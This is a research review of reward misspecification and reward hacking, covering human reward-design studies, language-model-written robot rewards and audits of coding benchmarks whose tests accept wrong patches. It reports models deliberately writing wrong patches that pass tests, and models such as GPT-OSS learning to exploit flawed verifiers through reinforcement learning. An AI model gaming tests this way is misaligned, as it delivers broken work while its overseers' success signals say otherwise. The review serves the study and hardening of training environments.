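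An agent maximises its total reward over the whole run, and 0.3 points collected at every step can add up to more than an occasional 1 point. Only 30 percent of participants said anything that showed they were thinking about totals. Booth and colleagues identify this neglect of totals as the main cause of rewards that failed to encode the task.

The better approach was to ask how an agent could collect the points. One participant noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. About half of the participants named a specific fault in the agent's behaviour at least once before changing the reward, instead of just trying new numbers.

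The simplest good choice was the true reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97 percent of participants shaped their reward. When Booth and colleagues later tested 107 of the participants' reward functions with four standard algorithms, the true reward did best with two of them.

The experiment is unusual as evidence about natural proxies because the participants could have just entered the true reward. Their failures came from trying to make learning easier. The bonus may have encouraged this because it depended on the agent's total score over all of training, which gave agents that learned quickly an advantage.

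### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Participants also tended to choose rewards that suited the algorithm they were using, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least for the easier placements, they retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent) had overfitted.

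One participant tried the reward function [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs with the DDQN algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

But the threshold for overfitting was low. A rejected reward had to beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps out of a million across 5,000 runs, or four steps per run. With three algorithms and an average of about four rewards per participant, there were several chances to cross that threshold. The test also doesn't show that the submitted reward was the better choice for the participants' own algorithms and settings, because Booth and colleagues did not rerun those.

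Their larger computer experiments support the general point more strongly. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, changed one setting at a time and compared how the rewards ranked by true score. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. For the 107 rewards that participants wrote, comparisons between pairs of algorithms gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance differences between runs would lower these figures somewhat, since each score averages only ten runs, but the rankings plainly don't carry over well between settings or algorithms.

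Overfitting differs from reward hacking because an agent that can't learn from an overfitted reward usually does badly on the proxy as well. Designers can easily confuse the two because they see only that the agent behaves badly, and the obvious response to both is to edit the reward. If the problem was the algorithm, the edit can make a correct reward wrong.

### Rewards for merging and landing

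In two smaller studies, specialists designed rewards for tasks with more attributes. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design a reward for getting a simulated car into the left lane of a highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The experts set the weights on six attributes, including speed, distance from other cars and control effort. The car planned its path using a known model of how it moved, so bad driving mostly came from the reward rather than a failure to learn.

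He and Dragan gave the experts ten minutes to get used to the attributes, then had them design rewards over four rounds, each with a new traffic scene. They compared three ways of choosing the next scene: at random, by how crowded it was, or with an algorithm that searched for the scene that would reveal the most about what the designer wanted. The experts produced 36 reward designs.

They judged the designs on scenes the experts had not seen, in which the other cars tended to start closer. They counted seven kinds of violation: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering too hard, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The car could commit several violations at once, and each time step with a violation added to the count.

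The algorithm's scenes led to the fewest violations on average. He and Dragan show the counts only in a graph, so the study is better evidence for a ranking of the three methods than for a failure rate. The counts also miss some bad driving, such as tailgating, which none of the seven rules forbids. In several of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision and broke none of the rules.

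The failures resemble the one in Hungry-Thirsty, where a reward worked when the food was close and failed when it was far away. The car crashed on one nearly empty road with only two other cars. A designer who tested only the most crowded scenes would not have tested that road.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The reward has eight weights, for things such as distance from the pad, engine use and crashing. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better flight, and they could see the total reward their weights gave each flight. They didn't train any agents themselves. Muslimani and colleagues did so afterwards and ran 125 test flights for each reward.

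Five participants worked without seeing a score for how well their reward weights agreed with the expert, a measure introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). Agents trained on four of their rewards never landed on the pad, and agents trained on the fifth landed there 99 percent of the time. The other six participants saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards had an average success rate of 63 percent.

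The failures, four in five, may not all be reward hacking. Muslimani and colleagues report how often the agents landed, not how well they scored on the participants' rewards, so some agents may have failed to learn. Two of the four rewards had obvious faults. One gave points for crashing and for running the engines, and the other gave points for moving away from the pad. Training one agent would probably have exposed these mistakes, which suggests how much designers depend on testing a reward before settling on it, a step this study left out.

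### Whether working engineers would do better

The samples are small. If the 30 participants in Hungry-Thirsty were a random sample of designers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share whose rewards fail to encode the task would be about 34 to 72 percent. Seven of the nine driving rewards score a crash above staying parked, which gives an interval of 40 to 97 percent. Neither group was a random sample of working engineers.

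The toy tasks could bias the rate in either direction. Hungry-Thirsty has only four numbers to set and a true reward that fits on one line, yet over half of a fairly expert group got it wrong. A real driving reward has far more attributes and no agreed formula to check it against, so mistakes should be more common. On the other hand, someone on a real project would easily notice an agent that stands at the water all day, so the toy tasks could also overstate the rate.

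More time would surely have helped some of these people, since an hour is very little for choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings together. In the Lunar Lander study, three of the four participants who adjusted their weights at least 79 times ended up with agents that landed on the pad at least 99 percent of the time, compared with one of the seven who made fewer adjustments. This is only weak evidence that more time helps, because two of those three also had the agreement score to guide them. The absence of catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers also suggests that more time helps.

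More time doesn't always produce a better reward, however. The autonomous driving researchers had no one-hour limit, and most of their rewards still scored a crash above staying parked. In Hungry-Thirsty, most participants in the overfitting test had already tried a reward that did better than their submitted one with at least one standard algorithm, so further editing did not reliably improve the reward.

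Trial and error fixes only the faults that appear in trials. An engineer with a month instead of an hour will see more of the agent's behaviour and correct more of what looks wrong. But if the car has to drive in every test, testing won't show whether driving badly earns more reward than not driving at all. Knox and colleagues made that comparison by calculating the total reward for a trip that nobody had simulated, which takes a few minutes and requires no training.

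## Reward functions written by language models and shipped with robotics benchmarks

Language models can do much of the trial and error in reward design. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for this, and many later systems follow the same pattern. Nobody deliberately adds flaws to these rewards, so they are natural proxies if a language model counts as a competent designer. But most of these systems choose the best reward using a second measure, which a person wrote for a benchmark and which can also be wrong.

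### The design loop

Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward function removed. The model writes several candidate rewards as Python code. Eureka trains a separate policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores highest. It then shows the model how the value of each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch of variations. Eureka uses 16 candidates per round for five rounds and runs the whole search five times, so it considers up to 400 rewards per task.

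*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of a real Eureka run in which a robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded in 89 percent of tests and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward, which had separate terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and prompted the model to improve it.

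As in the Lunar Lander study, a policy that never succeeds may have failed to learn rather than hacked its reward.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's final rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks. Counting ties as wins, Eureka's rewards won on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively but still did much better.

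### Two proxies in one search

Suppose a designer wants a humanoid robot to walk. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for such robots, includes a hand-written reward for walking. This reference reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed (with a target of 1 metre per second) and low control effort. A language model writes another reward, and the policy trains on that one. The generated reward is therefore a proxy for the reference reward, which is itself a proxy for what the designer wants.

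The search optimises the reference reward even though no policy trains on it. In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, most searches train 40 policies and keep the generated reward whose policy scores highest on the reference reward or on a success check. The search usually rejects a flawed generated reward because its policy scores badly, but it doesn't correct flaws in the reference reward and may even favour candidates that exploit them.

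Revision didn't make the generated rewards more like the reference reward. The same researchers measured the distance between them on a scale where 0 means the two rewards favour the same policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, three of the four systems they measured scored about 0.2, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.92. The distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision, and closer rewards did not produce better policies.

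Some systems do without the reference reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether each policy followed the instruction, but this judgment is also a proxy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the ratings of one such judge differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the best policies, almost twice as much as for weaker ones. Human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 at every level of policy performance.

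### Flaws in the generated reward

Gridworld puzzles have a clear true reward, so failures are easier to identify. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used puzzles such as one where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting reward, and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

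In the larger version of that puzzle, agents trained on first-draft rewards from Claude Haiku averaged a 58.3 percent success rate over ten runs, each with a different reward. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, close to the largest possible, so most of the agents must have solved the puzzle either almost every time or almost never. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents on one fixed reward, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

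About four in ten first drafts therefore failed, but not necessarily through reward hacking. An agent with no extra rewards succeeded only 2.3 percent of the time, so a bonus too small to help would also have left the success rate near zero. Other drafts failed because the model made errors about how the simulator works, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

With up to three revisions based on short training runs, the success rate rose to 97.6 percent. But a more detailed first prompt produced much of that improvement without revision. In a later experiment, the first prompt listed every action and warned against bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly. First drafts then averaged 79.2 percent for Haiku, 91.1 percent for the stronger Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision made no statistically clear difference for any of the three. The failure rate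 of generated rewards thus depends heavily on which model writes them and what its prompt contains.

Wang and colleagues also show why counting hacks automatically would be risky. Their detector raised an alarm when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Running and hopping tasks have no success check, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The detector raised an alarm in every round of these tasks, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On one gridworld task, switching the detector off raised the success rate from 71 to 100 percent, but each condition had only three runs.

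### Rewards written from a description alone

Revising a reward in this way requires training policies and watching them, which can be too expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how well a language model writes rewards without that feedback. They asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators. For each simulator, they used two rewards from Pan and colleagues' study as targets. They ranked 500 recorded runs by the generated reward and by the target, and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau.

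In the most favourable version, the prompt included a description of the target that another model had written while looking at its code.

| Simulator | Target reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | 1.00 |
| Traffic | Speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration | 0.17 |
| Glucose | Cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.84 |
| Glucose | Health risk and insulin use | 0.21 |
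| Pandemic | Health, light restrictions and stable rules | 0.58 |
| Pandemic | The same, plus political cost | Near zero |

Each average comes from only three attempts, but the gap between the best and worst is large. The last row's low score is surprising because the description gave the exact trade-offs between the terms. But it left out the 0.5 percent threshold below which tightening the rules has a political cost, and mentioned only an infection rate that was "negligible or very low". The political penalty can outweigh everything else in that reward, so a wrong guess about the threshold could badly distort the ranking.

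Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results when they asked the model to choose between imagined outcomes, then fitted a reward to its choices. With the same detailed descriptions, agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.84 for glucose health risk, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 for the fuller traffic reward.

No policies were trained on the generated rewards, so the study measures misspecification, not reward hacking. A low score means the model wrote a different reward from the one requested, but an agent trained on that reward might still behave acceptably. A high score doesn't prove that a reward is safe, because the 500 runs came from agents training on the target reward and would rarely include the behavior of an agent exploiting a bad one. For example, the perfect score in the first row is for average speed, the reward that led Pan and colleagues' larger networks to stop cars on the ramp.

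### How human ratings compare with benchmark scores

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published reward design systems on 21 tasks from the benchmarks Meta-World, HumanoidBench, Gym MuJoCo (mostly simple running and swimming bodies) and Assistax (a robot arm helping a patient). REvolve was the strongest of the six overall. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. They then built two new systems from a few simple choices, and these ranked first and second.

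To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated each clip for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, in every benchmark except Gym MuJoCo, for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give their rank correlation and its 95 percent confidence interval.

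| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

The two lowest correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because they could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark's score used information they lacked, so their disagreement is poor evidence against the benchmark.

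The raters were much harsher on HumanoidBench. The score here is the reference reward as a share of the 700 points that count as success. It rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling. But the correlation of 0.26 is unreliable and hard to interpret, because nearly all the ratings are close to the minimum.

Naturalness ratings correlated less strongly with the benchmark scores than completion ratings did, at 0.47 overall, 0.71 on Meta-World and 0.29 on Assistax. The raters also agreed less about naturalness. On clips that both of them saw, their ratings correlated at 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15 percent) had low naturalness ratings. That percentage isn't a rate of reward hacking, because the researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores and an odd movement may be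 harmless.

### High scores without walking

The mismatch was clearest in HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Of the 67 trained policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, including some that flailed frantically.

The raters gave the humanoid clips the minimum naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, so any nine clips from this set would probably have looked unnatural to them. The nine-out-of-nine result shows that a policy can score well without moving normally, but it doesn't show that policies with high scores move more strangely than policies with low scores.

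The raters also co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. Outsiders might have been more lenient, although the raters reported high confidence in all 73 of these judgements.

It is also unclear from the high-scoring policies what caused the flailing. They were trained on generated rewards, so those rewards could have caused it, or the learning algorithm could have happened to find a strange way of moving. The reference reward might have been a good description of walking that no policy had learned to satisfy properly.

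To rule this out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring trained policies. These handwritten policies are stronger evidence of a flaw in the reference reward because they involve no generated reward or training. Judging them also doesn't depend on how a rater uses a five-point scale, since a robot rocking in place clearly isn't walking or crawling.

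A robot can earn a reward for speed without going anywhere. One likely reason is that the reward counts speed at each moment, so the robot can gain more from each lurch forward than it loses from each lurch back. When comparing design systems, the researchers instead scored these tasks by average forward speed, which would give a robot rocking in place a score near zero.

People designed the scripted policies to expose the flaw, so these policies don't show how often training would find such behaviour. They also don't show that hopping earns more reward than a normal walk. If a normal walk earns more, a good enough learning algorithm might find it and abandon the hopping. But a designer who relied on the reference reward alone could not tell these policies from ones that walk.

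### Whether odd movement counts as hacking

A task description usually states what a robot should achieve but not how it should move. If someone only needs a robot to cross a room, an ugly gait may be acceptable, and even hopping backwards might do. Behavior the designer would accept shouldn't count as reward hacking, but rocking in place can, because it fails the task on any reading.

There is a stronger case for calling odd movement a failure when the instruction specifies how to move. Lee and colleagues told their systems that a humanoid should stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka, which chose rewards by success rate, produced a policy that delivered the package by throwing it. This counts as reward hacking if the instruction is the true goal, since the policy passed the success test without following the rest of the instruction. Lee and colleagues also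 criticise the benchmark's human-written reward for causing kicking or throwing, but that comparison is less fair because the benchmark had no written instructions until Lee and colleagues added them.

Such conflicts were uncommon on 12 tabletop tasks. Both Eureka and Lee and colleagues' system had high success rates and followed the instructions closely, according to a vision-language model that rated the videos. A robot arm fixed to a table has fewer strange ways to succeed than a humanoid that can kick, throw and fall over.

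People may also have preferences about movement that they never wrote down. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, measuring success by forward speed, then trained another version using written comments from a person who wanted a safer, more stable gait. They showed videos of both to 20 students, and a large majority preferred the second, although it ran more slowly. The first version had succeeded by the measure it was given, so the students' preference is evidence that the measure was incomplete, but not that the first version ran badly.

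In the most serious example in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. This was a single peak in a simulator, where contacts can produce brief spikes, so it may overstate the force a real robot would apply. The designers of the reference reward had anticipated this danger and included terms for contact force, but the robot still scored well.

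## Coding tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions

Judging code is less subjective than judging whether a robot is walking properly, because a wrong program usually gives a wrong result on some input, which anyone can check by running it. Several groups have counted how many coding tasks used to train or test language models would reward a wrong solution. One audit of two collections found that about a quarter would, but other counts range from almost none to 70 percent.

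### Test suites as rewards

Programmers check software with automated tests, which run code and compare the result with the expected one. These tests can also provide the reward for training a language model. In a typical task, the model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, such as a bug report, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A grading program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This is a proxy reward, since the true reward is for fixing the problem without breaking anything else.

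OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench, the best-known collection of coding tasks. Each task is a problem that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed, and the tests come from their fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing.

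These tests are natural proxies because engineers wrote them in good faith, but for a purpose other than training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests submitted with a fix are meant to validate that one change. The developers knew what they had changed, and their colleagues could read the code before accepting it. In training, the tests have to correctly accept or reject any patch a model might write, and nobody reads the code.

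SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the engineers changed in their fix, not all of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took passing patches from three coding tools and ran all of each project's tests on them. On average, 7.8 percent of the patches failed.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong patch that passes its test. A function in a plotting library had to fit a curve to data with missing values, and the test used data with values missing from both columns. One coding agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately. It passed, but it stops with an error if only one column has a missing value. This looks like an ordinary bug rather than a deliberate trick, but the patch would have earned full reward in training.

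The builders of these collections usually check that the old code fails the tests and that the developers' own fix, called the reference patch, passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this shows a model can earn the reward, but not that its solution must be correct to do so. For SWE-bench Verified, software engineers also reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. But they mainly looked for vague descriptions and tests that reject correct solutions, so tests that accept wrong ones could easily get through.

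### An audit of two collections

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, set out to measure the share of hackable tasks. The first sample was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which developers mostly use to compare models rather than to train them. Rajan dropped one task because of a problem with its reference patch. The other 49 came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Astropy and Django. Rajan doesn't say how the tasks were chosen, but these two projects come first alphabetically, so the tasks may have been taken from the top of the list.

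Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write patches that changed the program's behaviour but still passed the tests. In two further rounds, the model could use the logs of its failed attempts. Rajan tested every patch with the project's own test program in a Docker container, an isolated copy of the software the project needs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed.

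The first round succeeded on 9 of the 49 tasks (18.4 percent), and the later rounds added five, for a total of 14 hackable tasks (about 28.5 percent). If the 49 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 18 to 42 percent. These results provide little evidence about the ten projects that Rajan left out.

Running the patches confirms that the tests accept them, but Rajan's rule for counting a task includes no separate check that the patches are wrong. The rule relies on the language model having followed its instructions, and some patches may have changed the program in ways that the problem description allows.

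The second sample was 20 tasks drawn at random from R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 tasks built for training. An error stopped one task, and on three others the wrong patch couldn't be applied. Of the remaining 16 tasks, 4 were hackable, which gives the reported 25.0 percent and a confidence interval of about 10 to 49 percent.

Rajan calls this second figure a lower bound because the model had only one attempt per task. One failed attempt doesn't show that the tests would reject every wrong solution, and on SWE-bench Verified the extra rounds raised the count by more than half. The fair comparison is therefore between 25.0 percent and the first-round 18.4 percent, and the samples are too small to show whether the rates differ. The bound also applies only to the 16 tasks drawn, so the rate for all of R2E-Gym could be lower than 25 percent if the draw included unusually many hackable tasks.

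### Higher pass rates on hackable tasks

Rajan then looked at the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each a model or a coding tool built on one. On average, they passed the 14 hackable tasks 25.64 percentage points more often than the other 35. Hackable tasks might just be easier, so Rajan also compared tasks that human developers had placed in the same difficulty band. The gap shrank to 14.14 points, with a reported confidence interval of 11.80 to 16.48, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the hackable tasks.

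That interval is much too narrow. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding more submissions wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks. The standard deviation of average pass rates across tasks could plausibly be 35 points, if models nearly always solve some tasks and hardly ever solve others. The margin of error for comparing 14 tasks with the other 35 would then be about 22 points either way, so a 14-point gap could easily be chance.

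Even if the gap is real, it has several possible causes besides wrong patches that pass the tests. The difficulty bands are coarse, and since using them removed almost half of the original gap, finer ones might remove more. Rajan also identified hackable tasks by whether a model could get a patch past the tests, which may select for code that is easy for models to work with.

The gap could also come from overly strict tests in the other group. Tests that accept only one way of writing the fix will reject most wrong patches but also many correct ones, so a task with such tests looks robust and has a low pass rate. OpenAI found many tests like this in SWE-bench Verified. It also found that every leading model it tried could recall parts of some tasks or their solutions, presumably from training data. GPT-5.2 exactly reproduced the reference patch for a change to Django's login code, one of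 the tasks that Rajan later tried to repair.

Checking the patches that passed on the 14 tasks would show more directly how many were wrong. Pass rates alone can't show that, let alone whether training teaches a model to look for tests that accept wrong solutions.

### Repairing the tests

One remedy is to add a test that the wrong patch fails. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks that had scored poorly on a combined measure of quality, using one language model to write new tests and another to judge whether they would catch the wrong patches. The second model judged 10 of the 11 tasks fixed.

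Rajan then ran eight of the tests that the judge had approved, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct patch, and the eighth couldn't run in the test file where it belonged. Some of the six used the project's code incorrectly, and one was written as if a function did the opposite of what it does. Adding a test that fails on the correct patch could make a training task impossible to pass.

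In a second version, each new test first had to pass on the reference patch, which is the correct solution. Of 111 generated tests, six gave no clear result, and 65 of the other 105 (61.9 percent) failed on the reference patch. The procedure retried after each failure and repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Rajan estimates that it would have repaired three without retries.

Even the nine are uncertain, because the procedure still relied on the judge to decide whether a test would catch the wrong patch. It also tried each test on only one correct patch, so a test that accepted that patch could still reject other correct solutions.

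### Other counts of flawed tasks

Two other audits started with coding agents' patches that had passed the existing tests. *UTBoost* used patches submitted to SWE-bench. A language model wrote extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where a patch and the reference patch gave different results. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further by having a model write plausible wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them.

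*UTBoost* originally found weak tests on 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-benchVerified. *SWE-ABS* compared its own extra tests with those from *UTBoost* on the same 11,041 patches. The *UTBoost* tests rejected at least one patch on 10 tasks, while the *SWE-ABS* tests did so on 251.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. *SWE-ABS* found that its tests for 53 tasks demanded details of the reference patch, and it corrected those tests before arriving at its count of 251. Excluding those tasks instead would have lowered the count to 206. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned reward in training but failed a stricter set of tests. As the researchers refined their rules for what counts as wrong, the share of programs judged wrong fell from 68.84 to 47.57 percent. Many of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

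Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one that was wrong by this rule. The rule misses incomplete fixes and also flags some correct patches. Two of the researchers each checked 15 of the flagged patches, and one agreed that 10 were wrong, the other 12.

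Deleting part of the reference patch is a cruder way to get a wrong solution. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSWE, a collection whose tests were written by hand to accept any working solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, the patch still got full marks after losing one block of changes. But when the researchers deleted a single line from reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, none of the tasks with stable results accepted the damaged patch.

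Three more audits cover other kinds of task. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) finds confirmed bugs in some accepted programs that people had submitted to AtCoder, a programming-contest site. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues told models to look for shortcuts in tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. OpenAI had engineers and AI agents review tasks that an automatic filter had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

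| Audit | Tasks | Source of the wrong solutions | Flawed tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Veritas* | SWE-bench Verified | Reference patch minus one line | 0 of about 130 | 0% |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro | Reviewers' judgement of the tests | – | 4.1% (agents), 9.4% (engineers) |
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Verified | Coding agents | 26 of 500 | 5.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Command-line tasks | Models told to find shortcuts | 409 of 1,860 | 22% |
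| Rajan | R2E-Gym | Model told to write wrong patches, one attempt | 4 of 16 | 25.0% |
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified | The same, three rounds | 14 of 49 | 28.5% |
| *Veritas* | DeepSWE | Reference patch minus one block | 36 of 106 | 34% |
| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | Coding agents | 251 of 500 | 50.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym | Small model, eight attempts | 224 of 432 | 52% |
| *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* | AtCoder | Human contestants | 74 of 106 | 70% |

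Four of these rows are about SWE-bench Verified, and they range from 0 to 50 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how hard the researchers looked. One accepted wrong solution is enough to make a task hackable, so the share can only rise as researchers try more solutions or get better at recognising wrong ones. The count for command-line tasks has also changed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, an earlier paper from an overlapping team (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), put it at 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent.

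Counting patches instead of tasks gives lower figures. The *SWE-ABS* tests rejected 19.78 percent of the patches that had passed, and Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11 percent of the passing patches they studied were wrong. The wrong patches must be concentrated in certain tasks. The *SWE-ABS* data had about 22 passing patches per task, so if a fifth were wrong and spread evenly, nearly every task would have had at least one. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* but did not calculate an overall rate because of such differences in what researchers count.

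Figures for "broken" tasks need even more care, because they often count tests that reject correct solutions rather than tests that accept wrong ones. Rajan supports the 28.5 percent figure with OpenAI's finding that 59.4 percent of 138 audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. But most of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, and OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, which are unlikely to have overly lenient tests. OpenAI also estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, but tests that check too little are a small part of that. In SWE-Gym, 55 percent of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. When such a test rejects a correct fix, the model loses reward unfairly, which is a fault in the proxy but not reward hacking.

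### What environment builders report

These collections are all public, but AI companies also train on tasks they build themselves or buy. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training environments, for a newsletter published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. It remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. One founder said, "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking."

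Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, while Rajan's searches for wrong solutions that pass the tests cost less than 50 cents per task in model fees. A buyer could afford to run a basic search like this on every task, though finding nothing in a few attempts would be only weak evidence that the tests reject wrong solutions.

The interviews include no estimate of what share of tasks are hackable, and commercial tasks could be better or worse than public ones. Sellers test and revise their tasks before delivery, which nobody did for the tests in SWE-bench when they were first written. But interviewees described maintaining quality while producing more tasks as the industry's main bottleneck, and one lab researcher complained of many useless environments built around buggy copies of websites.

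## Whether training finds the flaws in language-model tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so a coding task that would reward a wrong solution affects training only if the model comes up with such a solution. In experiments on tasks with known flaws, some models hardly hacked after many variations of training, while another ended up hacking in 96 percent of its attempts.

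### Exploits that models rarely found

The research group EleutherAI set out to produce reward hacking to test ways of detecting and preventing it. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether solutions that pass the flawed one are genuine. Some exploits are trivial, and others would challenge the best open coding models. Every problem description contains hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit.

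EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model got a second try after feedback, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because it includes many genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. Hacking became common only when EleutherAI prompted the models to look for exploits, a setup it considered too unlike ordinary training.

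A second experiment measured models' ability to hack separately from their tendency to do it. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Testing only Qwen without asking for exploits would therefore have made the tasks look much safer than testing only GPT-OSS.

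Two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, did learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations of exploits or documents describing them. Both found their first exploits fairly easily. They also hacked more often on tasks unlike those in training, though unevenly, and they often gave up on an unfamiliar task after one failed exploit.

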